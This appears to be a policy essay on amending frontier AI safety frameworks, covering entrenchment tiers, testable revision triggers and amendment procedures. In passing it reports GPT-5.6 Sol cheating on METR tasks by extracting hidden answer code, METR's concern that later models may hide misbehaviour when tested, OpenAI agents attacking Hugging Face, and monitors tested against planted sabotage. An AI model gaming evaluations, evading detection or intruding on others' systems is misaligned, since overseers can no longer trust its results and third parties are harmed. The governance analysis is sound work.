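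By then some governments were arguing about whether the charge belonged in the fast tier. Several delegations held that mandatory payments fall outside the treaty's annex on air pollution, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Hostility to the charge probably explains most of the delay, but the charge's opponents could also dispute the procedure. Before anyone proposes a controversial change, an AI framework should name the person who decides which tier a change belongs to.

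### Limits on the power to amend

Some courts hold that certain changes are beyond the amending power. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Supreme Court of India ruled by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not alter its basic structure. The judges gave examples of its features, such as democratic government and the separation of powers, but did not agree on a complete list. In 1976 Parliament changed the amendment clause to declare its amending power unlimited. The court struck down that change in 1980, reasoning that a body with limited power can't use that power to remove the limits.

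In *Constitutional Amendment and Dismemberment*, Albert (2018) argues that changes of this kind are better called "dismemberment" than amendment, because they deliberately repudiate a constitution's essential characteristics. The term is useful for company policies because outsiders can refuse to call a change an ordinary update, even though no court will void it. But they will need some agreement on what was essential, and India's judges reached only a bare majority on whether there was any limit on amendments. A developer can avoid much of this argument by listing its core commitments in the policy.

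The philosopher Peter Suber explains why writing "this commitment may never be amended" doesn't work, starting from a puzzle about amendment clauses. A policy might have the rule "a change is valid only if the safety trust consents". The board and the trust could use this rule to replace it with "a change is valid if the board approves it". The new rule gets its authority from the old one but permits changes that the old one forbade. The Danish jurist Alf Ross modelled legal change as a deduction, in which the old rule and the fact that people followed it are the premises and the new rule is the conclusion. A conclusion can't validly contradict consistent premises, so on Ross's view a supreme amendment rule can't authorise its own replacement.

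In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) accepts that using an amendment clause to amend itself is contradictory, but argues that the change is still lawful. Americans have done this in 47 of the 50 states, with little controversy among lawyers. What counts as law depends on legal practice, which allows this paradox. Suber argues that legal practice doesn't allow rules that nobody can ever change, so courts typically approve a change to a rule that declares itself permanent.

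Even India's doctrine lasts only while judges uphold it, and the 1973 judgment overruled one from 1967. A developer can decide how hard a commitment will be to remove, but can't make it permanent.

### Protecting the amendment clause

A rule that makes a commitment hard to change does little good if a simple majority can repeal the rule. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish certain features, including the federal form of the state. Da Silva (2004) describes an argument by the jurist Ferreira Filho that two amendments would get around this prohibition. The first would delete the prohibition, and the second would abolish federalism.

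New Zealand's electoral law has the same gap. The section requiring a 75% majority doesn't include itself among the protected provisions, so on a literal reading a bare majority could repeal that section and then change the voting age. Oakley thinks the section arguably implicitly forbids this. She relies on a 2005 British case in which several judges said Parliament could not do in two steps what the law forbade it to do in one. New Zealand's courts haven't settled the matter. In a hearing transcript published by the Courts of New Zealand, one speaker pointed out that even this weaker protection makes Parliament confront openly what it is doing.

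New Mexico's constitution had a section stating that only a convention could change the main amendment procedure. According to Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, the state's attorney general advised in 1970 that an ordinary amendment could repeal this section. Three attempts to repeal it that way failed. But in 1964 an ordinary amendment to another article had limited what the legislature could consider in even-numbered years. One attorney general concluded that legislators could now propose constitutional amendments only in odd-numbered years, although the wording of the protected procedure had not changed. His successor denied that the 1964 amendment had changed the procedure at all.

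The constitution of New South Wales required a referendum to abolish the upper house of its parliament, and also to repeal that requirement. When the parliament tried to proceed without a referendum, the courts stopped it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol protected their fast route, the adjustment procedure, in a similar way. In 1990 they used the slower amendment procedure to change the majority needed for adjustments, as UNEP's text of that amendment shows.

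In an AI framework, the top tier should include the clause that sets the tiers, the rules for appointing any independent body, and the definitions on which the core commitments depend. If those definitions are easier to change, a developer that can't alter "no unsafe deployment" may still be able to weaken it by redefining "deployment".

### The case against entrenchment

Early rules may be wrong, and entrenchment protects mistakes as well as sound commitments. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. That protection at least had an end date, and Congress banned the imports from the first day it could.

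People may also entrench a policy merely because they favour it. In 2022 New Zealand's Green Party proposed requiring 60% of Parliament to approve any privatisation of water services. Parliament passed the rule in a hurry, but soon repealed it after critics objected that entrenchment was for the basic rules of democracy. The House has a useful rule that a proposal to entrench something needs the same majority that it would require for a later change. A company could likewise require the same vote to add a commitment to its top tier as to change one already there.

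Developers can also promise less because they fear being locked in. Suppose a developer expects to gain 10 units of trust from a promise but sees a one in five chance that it will prove badly mistaken. If nobody can correct the mistake, the developer loses 100 units, so its expected loss is 20 and it makes no promise. If an independent body can approve a correction after the developer has lost only 20, the expected loss falls to 4 and the promise becomes worth making. The developer promises only if $B > pL$, where $B$ is the trust gained, $p$ is the chance of a mistake and $L$ is the resulting loss. The numbers are invented and the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, but Anthropic's decision to stop listing specific controls because they were too rigid is consistent with it.

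Defenders of entrenchment reply that a framework can fix its purposes and leave its parameters flexible. A particular test of biological knowledge may prove flawed, but it is hard to imagine that a commitment not to release overly dangerous models would prove mistaken. This answers most of the worry about early mistakes. It works less well on the fear of lock-in, because a purpose vague enough to be safe from error may also be too vague to constrain anyone. A commitment to "act responsibly," for example, could stay in force for decades without preventing a launch.

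### When a parameter carries the commitment

This reply is hardest to defend when the change is to a threshold or score that decides when a commitment applies. Suppose a policy requires a full safety assessment for any model that scores at least 60 out of 100 on a biology test. The developer's last five models scored 35, 48, 62, 71 and 80, so the last three were assessed. If staff had set the threshold at 75, only the last model would have been assessed, even though the promise itself would not have changed.

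The Montreal Protocol has the same weak spot. Its limits apply to each chemical's quantity multiplied by a figure for the harm it does to ozone, and the parties can change that figure by adjustment. If they halved the figure, a country could produce twice as many tonnes under the same limit. The protocol at least requires them to base adjustments on scientific assessments and to win majorities in both groups of countries.

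A framework can assign each change to a tier according to its effect as well as its place in the document. Before approving a new score, staff would apply it to earlier models. If any of those models would lose a safeguard, the change would move up a tier. When replacing a whole test, staff would run both the old and new tests on the same models, because the scores aren't comparable. This check can miss problems because the next model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

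Another option is to make rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen. This suits a company that fears giving in to commercial pressure, but staff may hesitate to try a stricter test if they know they can never easily undo it. A trial period helps, because the stricter rule starts at once but expires after some months unless the board confirms it.

### Ten provisions in three tiers

Consider an invented developer with a board of nine directors, a safety officer and a safety trust of five outsiders. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The company uses three procedures:

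- **Tier 1:** seven directors vote for the change twice, at least 90 days apart, and four trustees consent.
- **Tier 2:** five directors and three trustees approve the change after 30 days' public notice.
- **Tier 3:** the safety officer makes the change and informs the trust. It takes effect after 14 days unless two trustees object, in which case it moves to tier 2.

| Provision | Tier | Approval rule |
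|---|---|---|
| 1. The company will not deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards | 1 | Full tier 1 procedure |
| 2. "Deploy" includes use by the company's own staff | 1 | Full tier 1 procedure, because a narrower definition would shrink provision 1 |
| 3. The rules for the tiers and for choosing trustees | 1 | Full tier 1 procedure, including for changes to this row |
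| 4. The biological threshold is meaningful help to a novice | 2 | Tier 2 to clarify or lower it; tier 1 to raise or remove it |
| 5. The cyber threshold is an attack on a well-defended target without human help | 2 | Tier 2 to clarify or lower it; tier 1 to raise or remove it |
| 6. The security controls for models above a threshold | 2 | Tier 2, with a written comparison of old and new controls |
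| 7. Models in their first 30 days of internal testing are exempt from some controls | 2 | Tier 2; expires every 12 months unless renewed by the same vote |
| 8. A score of 60 on the biology test triggers a full assessment | 3 | Tier 3 to lower it; tier 2 to raise it |
| 9. The questions in the biology test | 3 | Tier 3 if the new test flags every earlier model that the old one flagged; otherwise tier 2 |
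| 10. The company repeats its tests every three months | 3 | Tier 3 to shorten the interval; tier 2 to lengthen it |

Suppose the safety officer finds that a tenth of the biology questions have wrong answers. She replaces those questions, runs the old and new versions on the last five models, and finds that the same three models score at least 60 on both. The trust has two weeks to object. It doesn't object, so the corrected test takes effect. A month later, just before a launch, the chief executive asks her to raise the threshold from 60 to 75. She can't make that change alone, because the company has to publish the proposal, wait 30 days and persuade three people with no stake in the launch.

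Provision 7 shows the limits of the arrangement. Its exemption for early testing may be sensible, but it narrows provision 1, since provision 2 counts internal use as deployment, so it arguably belongs in tier 1. The company put it in tier 2 because researchers must run a model to find out what it does, and relies on the yearly expiry to limit the damage if that choice was wrong.

The strength of the trustees' veto also depends on which document contains it. If it appears only in a policy, the directors may be legally free to withdraw the policy, and outsiders probably couldn't challenge that in court. A veto in a corporate charter is harder to ignore. When a charter requires a large majority to change certain basic rules, removing that requirement usually takes the same majority, and shareholders can often ask a court to enforce the requirement.

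## Writing revision triggers that can be tested

A revision trigger is a stated condition that requires someone to review the framework, though the review may lead to no change. Tiered approval rules determine who must agree to a change, but they don't require anyone to check whether one is needed.

A revision trigger fires when its condition comes true, and someone then has to ask whether the company's rules, including its capability thresholds, are still right. This differs from a model reaching a capability threshold, when the company must add safeguards under the rules it already has.

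### The parts of a usable trigger

Suppose a policy promises a review "if capabilities change significantly". Two honest people could disagree for months about whether that has happened, and the company loses nothing by waiting. To make the promise testable, the drafter has to settle seven things. The table shows how they are settled for the invented developer with a safety officer and a five-member safety trust.

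| Part | Testable wording |
|---|---|
| What someone observes | The biology-test score of the company's most capable model, released or not |
| Method | The safety officer runs version 4 of the test three times on the first working day of each month, on a copy of the model that doesn't refuse questions, and takes the average |
| Level | The average is at least 10 points above the average at the last review, or is above 90 |
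| Who decides | The officer reports the score to the trust within two working days, and the trust decides whether the reading is valid |
| Deadline | The trust has ten working days |
| What must follow | A review of the biology threshold, test and controls within 30 days, and a public report that proposes an amendment or explains why the company needs none |
| Default | If the trust doesn't decide in time, the review starts anyway. If the review is late, the company can't give more people access to the model until it is finished |

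The developer can test this wording on its own history before adopting it. Its last five models scored 35, 48, 62, 71 and 80. If it reviewed the framework after the first, the trigger would have fired for the second model, which scored 13 points higher, and again for the third, which scored another 14 points higher. It would not have fired for the fourth, which scored only 9 points above the third. It would have fired for the fifth, which scored 18 points above the third, the last model to prompt a review. A trigger that compared each model only with the one before it would have missed that 18-point gain, because it came in two steps of 9. The separate limit of 90 is there because a model that scores 91 cannot improve by another 10 points.

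It is easy to choose the wrong person to decide whether a trigger has been met, because the people who measure a model often have no authority over the framework. In its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. In November, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She may be right, but Anthropic's own officer is the one who interprets the policy.

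Drafters may also forget to include a default. Without one, an official can avoid a review by never ruling on whether the trigger has fired. The default in the table prevents this by starting the review if the official doesn't rule.

### Six kinds of trigger

| Kind | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Review every 12 months | Ignores what happens in between |
| Capability | A test score rises by 10 points | Misses abilities that nobody tests for |
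| Incident | A model breaks into another organisation's computers | Fires only after something has gone wrong |
| Failed assumption | The company assumed users couldn't remove a safeguard, and someone removes it | Covers only assumptions that someone wrote down |
| Change in law or in rivals' conduct | A rival releases a comparable model without safeguards | Rivals' conduct is hard to verify |
| Repeated non-compliance | The company breaks the same rule three times in a year | Can reward the company for breaking the rule |

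A calendar trigger is the easiest to test because nobody can dispute the date, but its interval has to suit the speed of the technology. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold between yearly reviews and threefold between six-monthly ones. A calendar trigger therefore works best as a backstop for changes the other triggers miss.

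Triggers that depend on what rivals do need a source of evidence. OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. A company in that position can't test a condition such as "if competitors lower their safeguards". It could test "if a competitor's published safety report shows that the competitor released a model without safeguard X". This condition will miss secret changes, but it stops the company from relaxing its own rule because of a rumour.

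Non-compliance triggers can give teams a reason to break the rules. If three late evaluations in a year automatically led to a proposal for a longer deadline, a team could get the rule changed by ignoring it. The evaluations may be late because the deadline is unrealistic or because managers gave the work too few staff, so the review should first find out why. The company shouldn't loosen the rule without consent from someone outside the team that broke it.

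### Planning for assumptions to fail

These triggers draw on planning methods that predate AI frameworks. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed one such method, Assumption-Based Planning, for the US Army. Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) sets out five steps. The planner lists the assumptions behind a plan, then picks out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime). For each of these, the planner chooses signposts, which are events that would show the assumption weakening; shaping actions, which help the assumption stay true; and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

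Suppose a company relies on a filter to stop its model from answering questions about weapons. The filter protects the public only if outsiders can't get a copy of the model without the filter. The assumption that they can't is load-bearing, and it is also vulnerable because thieves may try to steal the model. A signpost might be an intruder reaching the servers that hold the model. Better security is a shaping action, and removing the most dangerous material from the training data is a hedge. The company can turn the signpost into a trigger by requiring a review of the framework within two weeks of any confirmed intrusion into those servers.

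METR has applied similar reasoning to AI models, though without using Dewar's name for it. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5, it concluded that small further improvements to similar models were unlikely to create dangers from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. That conclusion depended on later models being similar. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked for risky changes to what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded, and found none. The model could complete tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, with an uncertainty range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the trend. Because the assumption held, METR could keep its earlier conclusion without repeating the whole investigation.

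In planned adaptation, a regulator commits in advance to revisiting a rule and arranges the research needed to judge whether the rule is right. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for this combination in American environmental, health and safety regulation and found it rare (*Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, 2010).

One of their examples is the limit on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review such limits every five years. The agency set its first limits on particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres in 1997, while scientists still disagreed about the harm, and the government funded a large research programme at the same time. As evidence accumulated, the EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre in 2006 and the yearly limit from 15 to 12 in 2012. The adaptation worked, but slowly,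 with decisions nine and six years apart instead of five. The EPA had reached its 1997 decision only after the American Lung Association sued over an overdue review. An outsider usually can't sue an AI company for missing a review promised only in its own policy, so an automatic default is more important for AI companies.

The third method deals with timing. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues worked through an example from the Rhine delta. For each measure, such as a dyke, planners work out the conditions under which it will stop meeting its purpose. They map the measures that could follow it, then choose signposts to monitor and a trigger value for each. The trigger has to fire early enough for the next measure to be ready before the current one fails. If the current measure fails at level $F$, the indicator rises by $r$ a month and the replacement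 takes $m$ months to build, the trigger belongs at

$$F - rm.$$

Suppose a company's safeguards stop being adequate when its models score 80 on a test. Scores are rising by 5 points a month and better safeguards take four months to build, so the trigger belongs at 60. If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, the trigger has to drop to 48. A company that keeps it at 60 will finish its new safeguards six weeks late, because the score gets from 60 to 80 in two and a half months.

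London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, came out a year before the paper and uses the same approach. The Environment Agency tracks indicators such as sea level and the condition of flood walls, and reviews the plan in full about every ten years. The first full review, in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The monitoring changed the timetable while there was still time to build, but the walls may not be raised by 2050.

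### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, has an event trigger and a calendar trigger. Under Measure 1.3, a company that signs the Code must assess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, "has been or will be materially undermined". If that doesn't happen first, it must do so every 12 months, counted from when it places the model on the market.

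The chapter gives three examples of such grounds:

- The company will materially change how it develops models, and it can reasonably foresee that this will make the risk from at least one of them unacceptable.
- Serious incidents or near misses, involving its own models or similar ones, suggest that the risk from at least one of its models is unacceptable.
- The risk from at least one of its models has materially changed or is likely to, for example because a safeguard has become less effective or the model has new abilities.

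The second example also covers near misses in which nobody was harmed, and incidents at other companies with similar models. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 could therefore have given other signatories grounds to assess their own frameworks.

In the assessment, the company must judge whether its framework suits the risks from its models, given how it develops and sells them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. It must also list each time it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, explain why, and draw up a plan if there is a risk of further failures. The company must make any update without undue delay, include a changelog, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update.

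Anyone who knows the launch date can check compliance with the yearly duty. The event trigger is harder to test because it doesn't specify how to measure a material change, lets the company judge whether it has reasonable grounds, and sets no fixed deadline for starting the assessment. This vagueness is partly justified, because a list of exact conditions would miss dangers the drafters hadn't foreseen. But a company that sees a safeguard weakening in February could argue until its yearly assessment in October that the change wasn't material.

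Signatories could sharpen the trigger with information that the Code already requires them to produce. They must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what models can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when one of their models will first exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. Suppose a company forecasts this for 2028 or 2029, and its new model gets there in March 2027. The company was wrong about the pace of progress, and other parts of its framework probably rely on the same view. It could write "any model that reaches a tier before the earliest forecast date" into its framework as a trigger, and a regulator could check it in minutes.

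The independent experts who led the drafting recommended that the Commission regularly review and update the Code too, for instance every two years, and allow emergency updates with immediate effect only in very rare cases.

### Which of OpenAI's factors anyone could test

Section 7.2 of the *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to an assessment at least once every 12 months, counted from when the California law and the EU Code took effect. Launching a new model doesn't change that start date. The section also lists factors for OpenAI's legal department to consider.

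| Factor in section 7.2 | Could an outsider test it? | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in law or regulatory guidance | Mostly, since new laws and guidance are public | A law or official guidance that covers the framework changes |
| Changes in the capabilities of frontier models and related technologies | No, because almost every new model changes them | An OpenAI model reaches a risk tier for the first time |
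| New approaches to safeguards | No, because researchers propose new ones constantly | A published test shows that another safeguard stops twice as many attacks as OpenAI's |
| Other incidents affecting the industry | Partly, because many incidents are public but the section gives no level of severity | A developer confirms that its model broke into another organisation's systems |
| New industry best practices and standards | Standards yes, best practices no | A new edition appears of a standard that the framework cites, such as ISO 42001 |

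Even the testable factors may not work as triggers. OpenAI commits to an assessment "at least once every 12 months" and "based on factors considered by OpenAI's legal function". This could mean that a change in one of the factors may prompt an earlier assessment, or only that lawyers will consider the factors at the yearly one. Either way, OpenAI's lawyers decide how much a factor matters, and OpenAI has no deadline for acting on a change before the next yearly assessment. Adding "and will begin an assessment within 30 days of any of these events" would turn the testable versions in the table into triggers.

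OpenAI is more exact about its model reports, which describe the risks of particular models. For its most capable models, it checks every six months whether a report needs updating. It lists three reasons for leaving a report alone: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, another model under the Code's rules. The second reason saves work on a report that will soon be obsolete, but if OpenAI postpones the launch, the old report can stay out of date unless someone checks again. This exception would be safer if it lapsed after 30 days without a launch.

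Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1. On its website, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, promises to keep developing the framework as it identifies new and emerging risks. Nobody could test that promise, because only Google DeepMind knows what it has identified, and the promise sets no deadline for acting on it. The company has released a new version about every seven to nine months, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. That record is reassuring, but it doesn't oblige the company to revise the framework again. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version an improvement but found its new section on governance thin and still dependent on internal judgement.

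### False alarms

A precise trigger can still fire by chance. Suppose a company tests its models every month, and the models never change, but each month there is a 5% chance that the score reaches the trigger level by luck. The chance of a year without a false alarm is $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, so the company has a 46% chance of at least one needless review. With six independent indicators of this kind, that chance rises to 98%.

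Requiring two high readings in a row makes false alarms much less likely. The chance that a given pair of neighbouring months both give false readings is $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%. A year has 11 such pairs, so the chance of a false alarm during the year is below $11 \times 0.25\%$, or 2.75%. An exact calculation gives 2.6%.

That calculation assumes that errors in different months are independent, and often they aren't. If the test's answer key is wrong, the same error will recur every month until someone corrects the key. Suppose the overall rate of false readings stays at 5%, but after one false reading there is a 50% chance that the next is false too. The yearly chance of two in a row is then about 14%, more than five times what it would be if the errors were independent.

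Waiting for a second reading also delays the response to real changes. If the test detects a genuine change in 80% of months, the company waits for an average of 1.25 readings when one detection is enough and 2.8 when it needs two in a row. That extra month and a half is a large part of the time task length takes to double at the pace Faisal reports.

A company can avoid much of this trade-off by repeating the test within days instead of waiting a month, with fresh questions and a different person marking the answers. Fresh questions make the errors more independent. The first high reading could also lead only to a retest and a one-page memo, with a full review if the second is high too. The EU Code takes a similar approach to assessing models, where companies run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of training, and widen the assessment if the results call for it.

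### A 40-hour trigger and GPT-5.6 Sol

Some measurements are so uncertain that repeating them won't help. Suppose a framework required a review as soon as any model reached a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about one working week.

METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results with cheating counted as success and with those attempts excluded.

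| How METR treats cheating | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Fires if the estimate is at least 40? | Fires if the top of the interval is at least 40? | Fires if the bottom is at least 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | No | Yes, just | No |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| As success | Over 270 | None given | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

A framework that said only "a time horizon of 40 hours" would let the company choose between these answers after seeing them. Under METR's standard method, the trigger is clearly not met. But counting cheating as failure may hide a model's ability to break into the test to find the answer, which a safety reviewer would want to know about. If the framework uses the top of the interval, the trigger fires here however METR treats the cheating.

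METR didn't consider any of its three estimates robust, so it relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model wasn't far beyond existing ones and hadn't reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That approach was reasonable, but a trigger needs to specify in advance what happens when the evaluator can't give a reliable figure.

One option is to have the trigger fire when its measurement is unreliable. OpenAI does something similar with capability thresholds: it has treated models as having crossed one because it couldn't rule that out. But if no good test exists, such a trigger fires for every model. A company could limit the burden by having the first such review examine the test itself. Reviewers would have 60 days to find a better measure, and the trigger would stay fired until they did.

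The test that a trigger relies on can also change. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to Faisal, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could by then complete tasks of about a working week. That is close to a 40-hour trigger, so a small change in tasks or scoring could decide whether the trigger is met. A framework should therefore name the version of the test that its trigger uses.

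A trigger that specifies hours precisely will still fail if hours are the wrong measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that scores on tidy tasks that a computer can mark greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data, in which the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Results from METR's new tasks partly support him. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

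Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt that a 40-hour horizon means a model can do a researcher's job for a week, but a weaker reason to ignore the trigger. A revision trigger only has to give early warning, and a measure that rises sooner than real-world ability may do that well, though it would also prompt some needless reviews. A company could pair the horizon measure with a measure of real work, such as the share of its own research tasks that AI completes without help, and investigate any large gap between the two.

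Other measures have the same problem with uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, the estimate could not establish whether a trigger set at twice the earlier rate had been met.

### Triggers for loosening a limit

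Frameworks also need conditions for relaxing their rules. A limit that makes sense before anyone can monitor a model reliably may be needlessly strict afterward. If the framework has no condition for lifting the limit, the company will decide what justifies lifting it when it most wants to launch, a temptation Kydland and Prescott describe in their work on broken promises.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could change as human capabilities grow and as confidence increases in techniques for safety, security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first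 threshold, OpenAI suggests judging whether people can monitor the models.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Models read text in short pieces called tokens. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, then its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

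and its perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own log-perplexity values eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes a common limit that developers would not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

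The numerical half of this could become a good trigger. Developers can track the measure throughout training, so they could stop before crossing a limit. It also doesn't saturate the way exam scores do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a good candidate for such a measure.

But an industry limit can't simply adopt OpenAI's figures, because they come from tests on internal code that other companies can't use. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so two equally good models can have different averages per token on the same text. An independent body could solve both problems by testing every developer's models on a secret collection of texts and reporting the result per character. A more serious weakness, which Pachocki concedes, is that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity,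 so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became much more dangerous. A framework would therefore need a second trigger, based on what the finished system can do.

The conditions for loosening are much harder to test. Altman and Brockman don't specify whose confidence in safety techniques must increase, what evidence should increase it or how anyone would measure the growth of human capabilities. They also give no figure for the first limit and accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. This is understandable in a short statement of principles, but using "when confidence increases" as a trigger would let any sufficiently optimistic developer lift the limit. Pachocki's milestone is better because someone could check whether a new monitoring method exists, although its existence doesn't show that it works.

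A testable version might forbid developers to train a model below 0.70 on the independent body's texts until a monitoring system has caught all 300 sabotage attempts that outside testers plant without telling the developer where. A system that missed 1% of attempts would have about a 5% chance of catching all 300, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. A perfect result is therefore fairly good evidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of attempts of the kind the testers planted.

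An AI model's own attempts might be harder to spot. Pachocki expects more capable models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, but METR said it might become more concerned if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A year-on-year fall in incidents is therefore a poor trigger for loosening a limit, although a rise is a good trigger for tightening one.

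The defaults should also differ. When a trigger may have fired and nobody decides, the stricter rule should apply if the trigger is for tightening, and the existing limit should stay if it is for loosening. A false alarm then causes the company some delay, whereas a limit lifted by mistake could lead to irreversible harm. An automatic tightening can start as a trial period of, say, 90 days, so that false alarms don't become permanent restrictions. A loosened rule can include a condition that restores the old limit at once if the monitoring system misses a planted attempt in any later test.

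## Carrying out an amendment, from proposal to publication

When a review finds that a rule needs changing, someone has to draft the new text, win approval for it and bring it into force. The table compares how Anthropic does this under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, with how OpenAI does it under its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The last column gives the minimum that California's SB 53 requires of the largest developers.

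| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SB 53 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, five named officers or executive leadership | Left to the company |
| Material and minor changes | Same route for both | Extra steps for material changes, with no definition of "material" | Duty to publish reasons only for material changes, with no definition in the clause |
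| Who approves | Board of directors, "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No approver named; two boards receive material updates "for oversight" | Left to the company |
| When the public learns of it | On or before the day the change takes effect | Within 30 days after a material update | Within 30 days, for a material change |
| What the company must explain | What changed | What changed and why, for material updates | Why it made a material change |
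| Later check | Outside review of procedure about once a year | Assessment at least every 12 months | Review at least once a year |

Google DeepMind's procedure is harder for outsiders to judge because its framework has only a thin section on governance, which an external review criticised. Google is one of the largest developers, so the framework it publishes under the Californian law must still meet that law's minimum requirements.

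### Proposing a change and giving reasons

The policy's wording suggests that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree to a proposal. If so, either of them can stop a change before the board sees it, even one that would make a rule stricter. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, but the governance section describes no similar way for them to report a rule that doesn't work.

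OpenAI lets more people propose amendments, including its chief information security officer, who can suggest a better control when one is failing without first persuading the chief executive. But a longer list also includes more people who may want to change a rule simply because they find it inconvenient. The list is probably too short if staff have worked around a broken rule for months and nobody has proposed a replacement.

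Whoever proposes the change should write down the reasons before anyone votes, because people who explain a decision afterwards tend to defend it. One way to test a reason is to ask whether it would justify the opposite change equally well. For example, "The science of testing is developing quickly" could support a longer or a shorter interval between tests, so it doesn't justify either change.

A better statement gives the evidence that the old rule failed, lists the alternatives the drafters rejected, and discloses whether the company was able to comply with the old rule. For its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals, Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. When OpenAI accepts the risks that remain in a model, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. A statement of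 reasons for an amendment could do the same, so later reviewers would know what to look for.

### Who decides what is material

A material change alters what the framework requires, while a minor one might correct a spelling mistake or a broken link. Treating them differently saves time, but it gives whoever sorts them a good deal of power. At OpenAI, only material updates go to the two boards and require a public explanation. The legal department oversees the process, so it presumably decides which updates are material. Lawyers are well placed to see whether a change affects the company's legal duties, but they may be less likely to notice that a new scoring method would pass a model that the old one flagged.

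Anthropic avoids the problem by sending every change to its board, but directors who regularly approve footnote corrections may start to treat all amendments as routine.

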